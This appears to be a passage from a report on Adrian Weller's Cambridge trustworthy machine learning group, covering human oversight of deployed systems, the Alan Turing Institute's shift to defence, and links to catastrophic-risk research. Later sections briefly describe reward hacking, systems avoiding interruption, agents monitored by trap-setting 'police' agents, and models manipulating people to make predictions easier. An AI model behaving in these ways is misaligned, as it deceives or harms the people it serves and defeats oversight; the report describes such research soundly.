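- **Rules and norms.** A law firm might allow a chatbot for internal research but block it for advice to clients.

Withdrawal can also be partial, as when a content moderation tool displays a warning and suggests that a person review the post.

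The rule is built into software because instructions alone may not change what people do. Bhatt and Sargeant describe a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot that happened even though Tesla had told drivers to stay in full control. In a 2023 case, a California jury decided that Autopilot was not to blame, because Tesla had given that warning.

They also point out that involving a person may not satisfy European data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects. A decision can still count as fully automated if the person has no real influence on it. Withdrawing the algorithm from a case guarantees that the person has real influence on that decision.

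The proposal includes no experiment, and its claims that withdrawal would save money and improve an organisation's reputation are untested. Babbar's second experiment offers some support for withholding misleading advice. The main difficulty is choosing the threshold for uncertainty. A strict one could mostly affect groups with little training data. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) addresses this problem in credit and content moderation, and favours showing uncertain predictions with a warning over hiding them. But a warning works only if people heed it, and the people who picked wrong answers from Babbar's lists were already looking at a display of uncertainty.

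### Predicting heart disease

Medicine has better outcome data than criminal justice, and van der Schaar's group used such data to test AutoPrognosis, a program that tries many machine learning methods and combines the best into one model. In a 2019 paper in PLOS ONE, Ahmed Alaa, van der Schaar and colleagues used it to predict heart and circulatory disease within five years among 423,604 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large health study.

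Each model was scored on how well it ranked people by risk. A score of 1 means that everyone who became ill had a higher predicted risk than everyone who didn't, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Framingham score, an established method | 0.724 |
| Standard statistical model, usual risk factors | 0.734 |
| Standard statistical model, all the available information | 0.758 |
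| AutoPrognosis | 0.774 |

AutoPrognosis correctly identified 368 more of the 4,801 people who became ill than the Framingham score did. Most of this improvement came from the extra information it used, since a standard model with the same information achieved about two-thirds of the improvement. This matters for deployment because the study used more than 400 facts about each person, far more than a family doctor has to hand. Doctors could easily ask patients about some of the useful ones, such as their usual walking pace.

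This is a serious test of a model on many people with known outcomes, but it does not test safe deployment, because no doctor used the predictions and no patient's treatment changed. UK Biobank's volunteers are also healthier than the general population. To find out whether the model helps patients, researchers would have to give it to some doctors and not others, then compare their patients' outcomes.

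### A certification pilot in finance

*Context-specific certification of AI systems*, published in 2025 by Kendall Brogle, Weller, Bhatt and others, proposes that independent bodies certify individual AI systems until legislation is in place. Certification here means a review against a list of requirements, with no mathematical guarantee. The paper reports a pilot in the financial industry, probably the one described in the Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI*, since Bhatt lists the institute among his funders.

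That pilot took place in 2023 as part of a Standards Council of Canada project. The system belonged to ATB Financial, an Alberta bank with nearly 800,000 clients, and suggested what staff should discuss next with each customer. The institute first adapted its requirements to this use, with help from subject experts. It then sent the bank questions and reviewed the answers and supporting documents, and FAIRLY AI, a compliance company, helped test some of the safeguards. Finally, the institute scored the evidence and gave the system a provisional certificate.

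The pilot shows that a bank can get through such a process. It provides little evidence about whether customers were better off, because the institute gives no figures for outcomes such as how many people bought something unsuitable after one of these conversations. The institute also wasn't very independent of ATB, which was a member and had built up its responsible AI work with the institute's support, so the institute was partly assessing its own advice. Suggesting a topic of conversation is also a fairly mild use of AI, and a system that refuses loans would be a harder test.

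### Twenty systems in use

In *Documenting Deployment with Fabric* (2025), Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues, including Weller and Bhatt, set out to record what safeguards organisations use in practice. The Turing Institute's ethics board approved the study. Over five months the researchers sent more than 80 invitations, mostly through their own contacts. They interviewed practitioners for about 45 minutes each and worked with them during the call to draw a diagram of each system. They compiled 20 systems into Fabric, a public collection, and sorted them by how much control a person has over the final output.

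| Human oversight | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system's output is final | 4 | Reports on older people's physical risks |
| The output is final unless a check sends the case to a person | 4 | Insurance claims |
| A person must approve the output | 5 | Credit applications |
| A person does the work with the system's help | 7 | Chest x-rays |

In the system for older people, a physiotherapist films a patient doing exercises, and one model turns the video into a moving skeleton. The physiotherapist checks the skeleton and can ask for another recording. A second model then writes the risk report, which goes to the patient without anyone checking it. The organisation could still have truthfully said that the system had a "human in the loop", because the physiotherapist checks the first model's output.

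The only decision the insurance system can make without an analyst is to deny a simple claim, when its confidence is high enough. It sends all other claims to an analyst. Customers can appeal a denial, but they have to notice the mistake and do the work of correcting it.

Jorgensen and colleagues also looked at the rules around each system, from a developer's own judgment up to legal regulation. All four systems whose output was final came under regulation. This is only partly reassuring, since an organisation can comply with data protection law and still give a patient a wrong report. The researchers say that three of the four systems in the next category relied on ad hoc practice, the weakest kind of rule. Elsewhere they say that one of these three had an organisational policy, so the categories evidently leave room for judgment.

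Most of the practitioners couldn't name any guidelines on good AI governance, though they could name the regulations and industry standards that applied to them. Many of their organisations had bought systems from other companies and had less control over how these worked. Zilka, Sargeant and Weller found a similar problem in policing, where forces complained that suppliers wouldn't share enough information.

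The twenty participants were volunteers from the researchers' own networks, so they are not a representative sample, and organisations with poor safeguards had good reason to decline. The researchers could not check what practitioners told them. They acknowledge that Fabric can't show whether any of the safeguards work, and they plan to study that next. The Cambridge work on police tools, on advice and on certification has the same gap, because none of it counted the mistakes that affected people after a system went into use. The insurer could start by having analysts re-examine a random sample of the claims that the model denied automatically.

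## The Alan Turing Institute link and advice to government

To find out what a system does in use, researchers need access to the police forces, banks and hospitals that use it. A university engineering department has little such access by itself, but a national institute with contacts across government could in principle provide it. Weller has held two leadership posts at the Alan Turing Institute and has advised several public bodies. The Institute has since changed direction under pressure from the government, which provides most of its funding, and his subject is no longer one of its main areas.

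### Joint posts

People with joint posts kept their university jobs and did part of their work for the Institute. Some were on secondment, which normally means that the university remains the employer and the host organisation pays the university for their time. Others worked partly for the Institute directly. The terms seem to have been loose. In EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), an independent panel that studied the Institute in 2023 asked it to decide how many of its staff should be on secondment, who counted as a visiting or "aligned" member, and how it would manage conflicts of interest.

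None of Weller's published profiles says how his time or pay is split. UKRI's auditors found that the Institute's staff didn't fill in timesheets consistently, so the Institute couldn't show that the salaries it charged to UKRI projects matched the hours people had worked. The auditors did not rely significantly on the figures for anyone who didn't spend all their time on one UKRI project, which would include almost everyone with a second job at a university. They did not suggest that anyone had taken money for work they hadn't done.

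EPSRC's core grant of £15 million a year paid for the executive, legal and personnel staff, rent, computers and some support for research. Most of the research needed money from elsewhere. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, for example, put £10 million into a data-centric engineering programme led by the Cambridge engineer Mark Girolami.

Weller was the Alan Turing Institute's programme director for AI before he took the narrower post of head of Safe and Ethical AI. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Programme Director for Artificial Intelligence (AI), Alan Turing Institute* describes him as running the AI programme while also leading work on safe and ethical AI as a Turing Fellow. By 2023, Mike Wooldridge was the Institute's Director of Foundational AI, and David Leslie was its director for research on ethics and responsible innovation.

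These posts probably helped the Cambridge group most by giving it colleagues. Matt Kusner, who was at the Institute when he co-wrote *Counterfactual Fairness*, also co-wrote *Blind Justice*. Carolyn Ashurst, Matthew Wicker and Ali Shahin Shamsabadi worked there when they wrote papers on fairness and certificates with Weller. Bhatt also worked there, as a senior research associate. The Institute also had a team of research software engineers that the panel thought no university and few companies could match.

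The Institute offers doctoral students nine-month placements, during which they keep their own supervisor. According to C2D3, three Cambridge students, one of them from Engineering, have places for 2025–26. Students can also join data study groups, in which a team works for a week or two on a problem from a company, charity or public body. By 2023 the Institute had held 20 of these events, with more than 1,000 participants.

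Workshops were a relatively small part of the link. Weller lists 46 events that he helped to organise, eight of which involved the Institute. Their topics ranged from the interpretability of algorithms in 2017 to AI and journalism in 2025. Most of the other events took place at academic conferences and would have happened anyway.

The evidence on whether the Institute helps researchers gain access to public bodies is mixed. The Institute brought Weller together with the data protection regulator for a series of workshops, which a single university would have found harder to arrange. But Jorgensen, Weller and their colleagues had to find most of the organisations for their collection of deployed AI systems through their own contacts.

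Other Cambridge academics had more say over the Institute as a whole. Girolami became its first Chief Scientist in October 2021 and kept his Cambridge chair (University of Cambridge, *Mark Girolami*). His duties included the Institute's scientific strategy and its approach to ethics and responsible innovation (University of Cambridge, *Professor Mark Girolami selected as Chief Scientist of The Alan Turing Institute*). Frank Kelly, the mathematician whose road network example Weller used in his lecture on transparency, sat on the board.

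### From founding partner to network member

Cambridge originally had a formal say in how the Institute ran. The agreement between the founders involved the trustees in operational decisions and gave each of them a veto. According to EPSRC's panel, this made decisions slow and over-represented the founding universities. The panel found this hard to justify, particularly because those universities no longer paid any of the core funding.

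Two changes reduced Cambridge's privileges. From 2023 the Turing University Network gave other universities some of the access the founders had. EPSRC also made further core funding conditional on a new constitution. The chair of the Institute's board reported that the founding universities had agreed to revise its governance in 2023–24. Cambridge researchers can still apply for placements, funding and fellowships, but now on much the same terms as everyone else.

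Academics elsewhere had complained for years. Some told the panel that they felt shut out, that the Institute competed with them for grants, or that a single university could have carried out its research. Others said the opposite. The Cambridge group's work supports both sides on whether a single university could have done the research. Most of its papers on fairness and certificates needed only a few researchers and a laptop, so a university could have produced them, though perhaps not with the same mix of people. The workshops with the regulator are a better example of what a national institute can add.

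The panel cited "verifying fairness in AI models" as an example of internationally leading research at the Institute. It named no researchers or papers, and several groups there worked on fairness, so it is unclear whether the praise covers work by Weller's group.

### Advisory roles and what came of them

Weller's advisory roles show that officials wanted his advice. To show that they took it, one would need to know what he recommended, whether the advisory body agreed, and whether a government then acted. What the bodies decided and what governments did is largely public, but Weller's own recommendations are not, because these bodies publish their conclusions collectively.

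The government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in 2018 to advise it on data and AI, and Weller joined its board. In November 2020 the CDEI published a review of bias in algorithmic decisions in recruitment, finance, policing and local government. It recommended that public bodies should have to publish information about any algorithm with a significant influence on important decisions about people. The government acted on this slowly and only in part. It introduced a standard form for publishing the information in 2021 and made it compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but the requirement did not cover police forces, where Zilka, Sargeant and Weller had struggled to learn which tools were in use.

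The same review warned that many organisations wrongly believed data protection law prevented them from collecting data on race or sex to check for bias. *Blind Justice*, which Weller co-wrote, had tackled a similar problem two years earlier. This is the clearest overlap between the group's research and official advice, but many others were making the same point, and the CDEI had its own staff to write the review. The government disbanded the advisory board in 2023.

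The Institute's workshops with the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, ended in 2022, and the ICO published new guidance on fairness in AI in March 2023. The ICO said it updated the guidance because companies had asked for clearer rules, a request it would have needed to answer even without the workshops, so the timing is only weak evidence that the workshops influenced the guidance.

Weller was one of 24 members of the expert group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. Governments then negotiated the text, and all 193 member states adopted it in November 2021. The recommendation isn't binding, and because diplomats rewrote the group's draft, it reveals very little about any one member.

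Weller was Specialist Adviser to the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, which reported in December 2023. A specialist adviser helps members understand the subject and the evidence, but the members decide the conclusions. The committee urged caution and asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The government agreed that caution was needed but declined to adopt a definition. Of all Weller's advisory work, the committee role is the closest to what ministers now want from the Institute.

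Weller has also sat on a working group of the IEEE, an engineering body, on a standard for explainable AI. As with his other roles, his membership shows that the people in charge of such bodies regarded him as an expert, but not that he influenced any rules.

The evidence that officials took the Institute's advice is better for its public policy programme, a separate team. That team and the ICO wrote a guide to explaining decisions made with AI, which the regulator published as its own guidance in 2020. According to the Institute's policy pages, the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, adopted the team's method for assessing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights in December 2024. The Institute also told EPSRC's panel that a dozen government departments had used its 2019 guidance on AI ethics, though that figure is its own.

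The panel's interviews with officials suggest that the speed of the advice was a bigger problem than its quality. Some departments trusted the Institute and valued having its staff work alongside civil servants. Others said it couldn't always respond as quickly as they needed. Academics who spend half their week in another city are badly placed to answer ministers' urgent questions, and the panel concluded that advising government would take a different kind of staffing. It was also concerned that nobody had overall responsibility for checking advice before the Institute issued it.

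### Large language models and the founding of AISI

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, critics asked why the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national AI institute, had done so little on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Martin Goodson, a data scientist active in the Royal Statistical Society, argued in 2023 that the Institute had failed to develop modern AI and had paid too much attention to ethics and policy. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, also judged that the Turing Institute had not kept the UK at the forefront of AI.

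The Institute's evidence to EPSRC's panel supports the complaint. When asked for its most significant achievements of the previous five years, the Institute listed data-centric engineering, guidance on ethics and standards, its partnership with the security services, the data study groups, and an annual conference. None of these was research on language models, although the panel was collecting evidence several months after ChatGPT had become widely known.

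Blaming ethics is less convincing, because it was one of five items on that list and the engineering programme had its own £10 million donor. A better defence of the Institute is that it could not have afforded to train a leading model on a core budget of £15 million a year, much of it for rent and administration. This answers only part of the criticism, because the Institute did not need to train such a model to study them or warn ministers about them.

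In 2023 ministers decided that they needed expertise on the most advanced models, and they built it outside the Turing Institute. They set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November and has been called the AI Security Institute (AISI) since February 2025. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whereas the Turing Institute is a charity with its own trustees. The trustees' vetoes and the complaints about slow advice would have given a government that wanted to move quickly good reason to create a new body, although there may have been other reasons, such as the handling of secret information.

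The panel interviewed Yarin Gal, a machine learning researcher from the Taskforce, and an official from the CDEI. It reported that there was no agreed account of how the Turing Institute related to AISI or to several other bodies with overlapping interests, and asked for a clear statement of who did what. The Institute's AI for Cyber Defence Research Centre, which is separate from Weller's team, has since done research with AISI and the AI company Anthropic on the security of language models.

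### The turn to defence

The Institute had begun to narrow its work before the government intervened. In 2023 it adopted a strategy, Turing 2.0, focused on defence and national security, the environment, and health. EPSRC's panel approved of the narrower scope but couldn't tell which existing projects would stop. EPSRC then awarded the Institute £100 million over five years, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute*. That is £20 million a year, more than the panel's minimum of £15 million.

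During the cuts that followed, at the end of 2024, 93 members of staff signed a letter saying they lacked confidence in the leadership. The Institute later told about 50 of its more than 400 employees that they might lose their jobs.

In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the Institute's chair, Doug Gurr. Kyle wanted defence, national security and "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that the country controls itself, to become the core of the Institute's work, and he suggested new leadership. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quotes him as saying that other activity would have to be "reoriented" to support this. Future funding would depend on the Institute carrying out his plan. He also wanted it to rely less on government money from 2026–27.

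The following month, staff sent a whistleblowing complaint to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They accused the leadership of misusing public funds, creating a toxic workplace and failing in the charity's mission, according to *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* (Claridge, 2025). They also warned that the loss of government funding could cause the Institute to collapse. The Commission was still assessing these allegations when Civil Society reported on them.

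On 15 August the Institute's leaders gave way to the government and promised to "step up" defence work, while continuing projects on health and the environment that served the government's aims or that outside funders would pay for (Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025)). The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation on 4 September, saying that the reorganisation was nearly complete and it was time for somebody new. The whistleblowers called her departure a "first step" and wanted changes on the board as well, according to the BBC's *Head of UK's Turing AI Institute resigns after funding threat*. Kyle lost the technology brief in a reshuffle the same month, but the government kept the policy.

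In October the Institute announced a new research programme to protect energy, transport and other essential services from cyberattack. It had also closed, spun out or completed 78 projects, so fewer than 78 were cut.

#### The arguments over the change

Critics objected for different reasons. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, accepted that some defence work would be welcome but called making it nearly all of the Institute's work "a perversion" of its original mission. He also objected to using the change as cover for bad management, and wanted the Institute to provide independent advice on the ethical use of AI (Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025)). Harin Sellahewa, a computing professor at Buckingham, doubted that people would still see such a narrow body as the national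 institute for AI.

Staff were at least as angry about how the institute was run as about defence. One employee told Times Higher Education that a single focus was too narrow. The employee also said that some board members and executives had been in post for years before Innes arrived, and that her leaving would not fix much. At a staff meeting after her resignation, leaders allegedly said that ministers weren't interested in digital society and policy. If so, this was bad news for anyone at the institute working on fairness or accountability.

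A government spokesperson argued that because the Institute relied heavily on public funds, ministers could fairly expect some say in how it spent them. Lord Vallance, a minister, told Parliament that September that the Institute had made progress but still needed to move from a broad collection of projects to a more focused model. Gurr also defended the outcome, saying that the Institute was now concentrating on areas where it could add something unique.

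The argument for focus is strong. EPSRC's panel had said much the same in 2023, before Kyle's letter, and few people would defend the way the Institute had spread its money. The argument for focusing on defence is weaker, because the Institute could equally have focused on health. It did already have partnerships with the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies, and the panel thought its security centre did work that would be difficult to arrange elsewhere. But the panel also warned that defence partnerships might conflict with responsible innovation, and nobody in the 2025 dispute seems to have explained how the Institute would handle that.

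The Institute was working on responsible AI before it adopted the three themes of Turing 2.0 (health, the environment and security) in 2023, although some press coverage gave the impression that it had drifted into responsible AI afterwards. Weller was helping to run a Turing workshop on interpretability in 2017, and the Institute published its guidance on AI ethics in 2019.

### Two verdicts in 2026

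In 2026 UKRI published the results of an independent midterm review of the Institute. The reviewers found clear evidence of scientific excellence but judged its strategy and value for money "not yet satisfactory". According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, they recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. They also wanted clearer priorities, an agreed way to measure value for money, outside stakeholders on the board, and the return of external scientific advice and scrutiny.

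The reviewers' last recommendation, to reinstate external advice, partly met the critics' concerns. It implies that the Institute had let lapse some of the outside advisory groups it had in 2023 for science, skills and engagement. An institute that takes its mission from ministers needs outsiders who can say when the science is poor more than most institutes do.

UKRI asked for a plan by September 2026 and would then have it independently assessed. The task of producing it went to a new chief executive, George Williamson, who had run the government unit that makes devices for the UK's spies. In October he said that the main focus would be national resilience, including protecting critical systems and detecting disinformation from hostile states. He accepted that the Institute couldn't match the budgets of the big AI companies, but thought it could build smaller, nationally owned models for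 start-ups. Stan (2026) reports in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* that he also said he had seen no convincing evidence for the probabilities some people in the industry give for AI wiping out humanity.

By the end of November the assessment had improved. Times Higher Education reported that reviewers saw "positive progress" on value for money and thought the Institute was on the right trajectory after its turbulent period. Progress from "not yet satisfactory" does not necessarily mean that the Institute is now satisfactory, and seven or eight months is too short for new research programmes to produce much.

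### Which Cambridge posts survive

C2D3 lists five Cambridge academics in leadership roles at the Institute. Its page is fairly recent, since it mentions students on placement in 2025–26, but it may still list roles that have ended. For some of the roles, other dated evidence helps show whether they are current.

| Person | Post at the Institute | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adrian Weller | Head of Safe and Ethical AI | Still on his own page in July 2026 |
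| Mark Girolami | Chief Scientist | Spoke for the Institute in that role in October 2025 |
| Richard Turner | Research lead, AI for weather prediction | Weather forecasting survived the 2025 cuts |
| Alexandra Brintrup | Theme lead, digital manufacturing | None |
| Jon Crowcroft | Researcher at Large | None |

Girolami's position is uncertain. In July 2026 the Alan Turing Institute advertised for a Chief Scientific Officer to set its scientific direction and convene its Scientific Advisory Board. These duties overlap heavily with his, so the Institute was probably looking for a successor, although it could have meant to reorganise the role around him. Candidates had to be eligible for Developed Vetting, the UK clearance for regular access to its most secret material. That requirement would rule out many foreign academics. It also reflects a change in the job since 2021, when the announcement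 of Girolami's appointment stressed ethics and responsible innovation.

Safe and Ethical AI is still part of Weller's job title. His own page is good evidence for this because it includes papers from 2026 and describes his earlier directorship in the past tense. Two Cambridge profiles, by CHIA and the university's AI website, give the same title, but they are undated and so can't confirm that it is current.

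It is more doubtful that the programme named in the title still exists. In spring 2026 the Institute's website listed its main research areas as defence and national security, environment and sustainability, health, and fundamental research. Safe and Ethical AI could be part of fundamental research, or one of the "other research programmes" that the site mentions but doesn't name in its menu. When the Institute advertised for a Chief Scientific Officer, the five other vacancies on its jobs page were all in defence or the environment. The programme may already have been minor in 2023, when EPSRC's panel interviewed about 60 people, including the directors of ethics research, public policy and foundational AI, but not Weller. Weller most likely still has a role at the Institute, and perhaps a few colleagues, but no longer a programme with much money or staff of its own.

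The Turing AI Fellowships have fared better, mainly because the Institute doesn't control them. On 16 November 2026 UKRI announced 20 new fellows, with more than £39 million of government money, in two schemes that EPSRC runs. One of them is Michael Inouye at Cambridge, who now holds both of the titles that people confuse. Another, Jocelyn Monroe at Oxford, will use the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy AI for detecting extremely rare events. Researchers can therefore still get public money for trustworthy machine learning under Turing's name, and spend it at a university, without going through the Institute.

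## Contacts with catastrophic-risk research

Nearly all the recorded contact between the Cambridge group and catastrophic-risk research has been through Weller. In January 2015 he went to a conference in Puerto Rico about the long-term future of AI. Over the next decade he organised workshops with alignment researchers, won a grant to study how AI agents might police one another, took posts with two organisations concerned with AI risk, and co-wrote papers about very capable systems.

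### Two conferences and a grant

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, organised the Puerto Rico conference. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names Weller in the caption to the group photograph, alongside Elon Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. One session was about whether an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people, was science or fiction, and whether anyone could contain the result. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) helped fund the event.

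The programme doesn't list Weller as a speaker or panellist. His entry in the attendee biographies, the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI*, covers his doctorate in statistical inference and his career in finance but doesn't mention AI safety. The organisers admitted no journalists, and participants agreed not to repeat what others had said without permission, so there is no public record of what he contributed. His attendance is evidence of early interest, but only weak evidence of anything more.

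Weller says he also attended the follow-up conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. All three founders of CSER gave talks or sat on panels there, according to CSER (2017), and people from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), where Weller has a post, also attended.

Kumar (2016) records in *AI Researcher Adrian Weller* that the Future of Life Institute recommended $50,000 for Weller's one-year project, "Investigation of Self-Policing AI Agents". One part of the project would add "police" agents whose only job was to watch other AI agents and report unusual behaviour, perhaps by setting traps. For example, if an agent handled a company's payments, a police agent might offer it an easy chance to steal and see what it did. Weller also wanted to consider whether the police agents should be allowed to act against offenders. The other part would use simple models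 of evolving agents to look for general conclusions. The proposal refers to "potentially super-intelligent machines", which puts it much closer to catastrophic risk than the later plan for his Turing AI Fellowship.

Neither Kumar nor the Institute's formal record, *Investigation of Self-Policing AI Agents* (2023), gives the year of the award. Kumar lists a January 2016 workshop under it, so it almost certainly came from the 2015 round. The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reports that this round gave $7 million to 37 teams, an average of about $189,000, so Weller's award was small. The money for the round came from Musk and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, which in March 2015 had made AI a priority within its work on global catastrophes.

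The project seems to have produced meetings but no papers. Kumar reports two workshops under the grant, and no title on Weller's publication list mentions self-policing agents. The closest is a 2019 article he co-wrote on the motivations and risks of machine ethics, the attempt to build moral reasoning into machines. The grant is good evidence that Weller took the risks of advanced AI seriously enough to propose research on them, but it does little to show that the research happened.

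### Four workshops

One of the workshops under the grant was Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, held in New York in June 2016. Two of Weller's co-organisers, Jacob Steinhardt and Tom Dietterich, had also attended the Puerto Rico conference, which may well have led to the workshop. Two other co-organisers came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which studied how to keep AI that is much smarter than people from causing a catastrophe. Weller helped organise three more workshops of this kind.

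| Workshop | Other organisers | Topics closest to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| ICML, June 2016 | Steinhardt, Dietterich, Percy Liang; Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI | How people can monitor large systems and intervene |
| NIPS, December 2016 | Steinhardt, Liang, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, David Duvenaud | Getting a system to learn human values |
| ICML, August 2017 | Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli | Value alignment; reward hacking |
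| ICLR, May 2019 | Viktoriya Krakovna and others | Reward hacking; side effects; systems that avoid interruption |

ICML, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICLR are the main machine learning conferences. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer didn't intend.

The first workshop was mostly about ordinary reliability. *CfP: ICML Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* (Steinhardt, 2016) asked for work on robustness, adaptation and monitoring, with self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as examples. According to Kumar, participants discussed how to estimate cause and effect, defend classifiers against attack and train systems to avoid risk. Steinhardt's call for the second workshop added value learning and how to deploy autonomous systems when people can no longer monitor them all. Open Philanthropy, CSER and CFI sponsored that workshop. CSER counted 29 papers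 and said that such events "embed safety in the wider field", which suggests that it wanted to interest mainstream researchers as much as to support existing specialists.

The *Final call for Papers for ICML 2017 Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning* invited work on value alignment and reward hacking, but ICML's own summary, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, lists only robustness, awareness and adaptation as the workshop's focus.

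One stated aim of the 2019 ICLR workshop *Safe Machine Learning* was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. The organisers divided the subject into specification (saying what a system is for), robustness, and assurance (checking and controlling what it does), and put both kinds of research under each heading. Fairness and reward hacking both came under specification, because in each case the system's objective may differ from what people want. *SafeML ICLR 2019* lists many people, apparently the reviewers, including the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, as well as Nina Grgić-Hlača and Niki Kilbertus, who had both written fairness papers with Weller.

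About 100 people attended the ICLR Safe ML workshop, which accepted 35 papers. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) classed five of them as long-term safety. Of the other 30, 14 dealt with adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), five with interpretability and two with fairness. One of the long-term papers came from David Krueger, later Weller's colleague at Cambridge. It showed that a system trained to predict well may have an incentive to make the world more predictable. For example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee could wake the owner early, which would make the prediction easier.

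Weller organised four workshops in three years with catastrophic-risk researchers, which takes more effort than attending conferences. But even the workshop designed to join the two fields consisted mostly of near-term research. He doesn't appear to have continued organising such workshops, since none of the later events on his list has a title that refers to alignment or catastrophic risk. The closest is a 2021 Turing Institute workshop on interpretability, safety and security. Two of the papers he lists for a 2020 workshop called Safe AI are about fairness, so the word "safe" in a title doesn't reliably indicate work on catastrophic risk.

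### Posts

Weller says on his own page that he is an adviser to CSER and has joined the board of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He doesn't say what he does for either organisation, and his page is the only evidence for either post.

The CSER post could be anything from a regular consulting role to a courtesy appointment. CSER and CFI have had close ties from the start. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar bios* (2017), the philosopher Huw Price was academic director of both, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh ran CSER while leading a project at CFI. Someone with a senior post at one would likely know people at the other.

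The board seat is probably the stronger link, because board members normally have some responsibility for what an organisation does. Purdue University's *The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* describes the association as a non-profit that promotes research and shapes policy so that AI operates "safely and ethically". The association was meant to cover both safety and ethics, so Weller could have joined for either.

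### Making developers' claims checkable

Joint papers are better evidence than posts because they show what the authors agreed on. The first major one began as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by 59 authors on how outsiders could verify developers' claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. Twelve of them, including Avin and Belfield, summarised and updated it for *Science* in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021).

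Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield worked at CSER. Krueger was by then at Cambridge, and two other authors were at OpenAI. Weller was the only author from the Cambridge trustworthy machine learning group, but he was one of five listed after Avin as equal contributors, so he probably made a real contribution to the paper.

Avin and colleagues noted that more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI, often without explaining how they would follow them. They proposed seven mechanisms to help trustworthy developers show that they can be trusted.

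| Mechanism | How it would work | Obstacle in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Red teams | Experts attack a system to find its weaknesses | Organisations seldom shared what they learned |
| Audit trails | Developers record their data, tests and decisions | No standards for most uses of AI |
| Interpretability | Developers give faithful explanations of outputs | Few agreed standards, or tests of compliance |
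| Privacy-preserving methods | Developers train models without exposing personal data | Little standard software; low awareness |
| Third-party audits | An auditor sees confidential material and vouches for claims | Auditors must be trustworthy too |
| Bounties | Developers pay outsiders who find bias or safety flaws | Outsiders had little access |
| Incident sharing | Developers report failures, perhaps anonymously | Each feared for its reputation if rivals stayed silent |

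Much of this also appears in the Cambridge group's other work. Weller's 2017 paper on transparency includes the requirement that explanations be faithful. Avin and colleagues suggest using secure multi-party computation for audits, and *Blind Justice* uses the same technique.

The paper's examples of harm are accidents with robots, mistaken judgments in medicine and the courts, invasions of privacy, and misuse in surveillance, manipulation or war. It doesn't mention catastrophic risk. The two sides could agree because they had the same practical problem, that people outside a company can't see what it is doing. The paper is therefore good evidence of cooperation on governance but weak evidence of shared technical research.

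Another limit of the mechanisms is that they mostly don't address developers' motives, which matters more as systems become more dangerous. An audit could establish that a company had tested its system as it claimed, but the company might still release the system after seeing alarming results. Avin and colleagues recognise that failures must have "meaningful consequences", but the mechanisms can't supply these by themselves.

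Some of the same people made the clearest later use of these ideas. Weller's list includes *Frontier AI Auditing*, an undated preprint about independent checks on safety and security at leading AI companies. Its first author, Miles Brundage, also co-wrote the *Science* paper and was first author of the 2020 report. European law covers similar ground, but it is not good evidence of influence, because the EU's proposed AI regulation already included incident sharing, audit trails and outside auditors, as Avin and colleagues point out.

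### The agency paper

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) deals much more directly with loss of control. They presented it at the main academic conference on fairness and accountability, and wrote it to persuade that community to anticipate harms from AI systems that act with less and less human direction.

They don't define agency as something a system either has or lacks. They list four marks that tend to increase it, especially in combination.

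| Mark | A system has more of it if |
|---|---|
| Underspecification | it can reach a goal without being told how |
| Directness of impact | its actions affect the world with no person in between |
| Goal-directedness | it acts as if designed to achieve a particular measurable objective |
| Long-term planning | its decisions depend on one another over time, or it predicts far ahead |

A person using a search engine to write a literature review has to choose the queries, read the papers and compile the results. A more agentic system does all of this when given the topic. Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy. A factory robot may run for weeks without an operator, but they don't count it as an agent because it only carries out a fixed task. A bail tool that gives a judge a score would have very little agency, because it doesn't choose its method, make plans or release anyone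 itself. Most of the systems the Cambridge group has studied are similar.

Chan and colleagues expected AI systems to become more agentic because such systems would save labour, give armies an advantage and bring prestige to their makers, and because few rules restricted them. They thought agency could also emerge unintentionally as a by-product of making models more capable. They then discussed three kinds of harm.

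Some harms develop slowly across society. Social media companies already used systems trained to maximise engagement over long periods. Such a system can have an incentive to change what its users want instead of serving their current preferences, even though no single recommendation would look harmful.

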